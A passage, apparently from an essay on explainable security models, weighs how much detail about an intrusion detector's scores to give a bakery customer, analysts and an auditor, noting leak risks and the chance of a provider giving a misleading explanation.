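| Auditor | The full record, the policy and approval log, and supervised access to the June model | Whether the model really gives 0.90, and whether the provider followed its policy | Potentially enough to copy the detector and test attacks on the copy |

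The operator of a SYN flood would learn little from the customer's version that they couldn't have guessed. They would learn more if the provider added an exact limit, such as "39 requests in ten seconds would have been allowed", because they could then keep each machine just below it. The bakery doesn't need that number to repair its terminal.

The auditor's version is the most dangerous if it leaks, but it has the fewest readers. A secure room like the one Casper and colleagues suggest would reduce the risk of a leak. Analysts may need the SHAP values every day but rarely need unlimited queries.

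Offering different levels of detail gives the provider an opportunity to be dishonest. It might tell the bakery that the detector relied on connection requests when it had relied on TTL, because naming connection requests reveals less. The auditor should therefore receive the explanation the provider sent to the bakery and test whether reducing the connection requests, with the TTL unchanged, would have lowered the score below 0.80.
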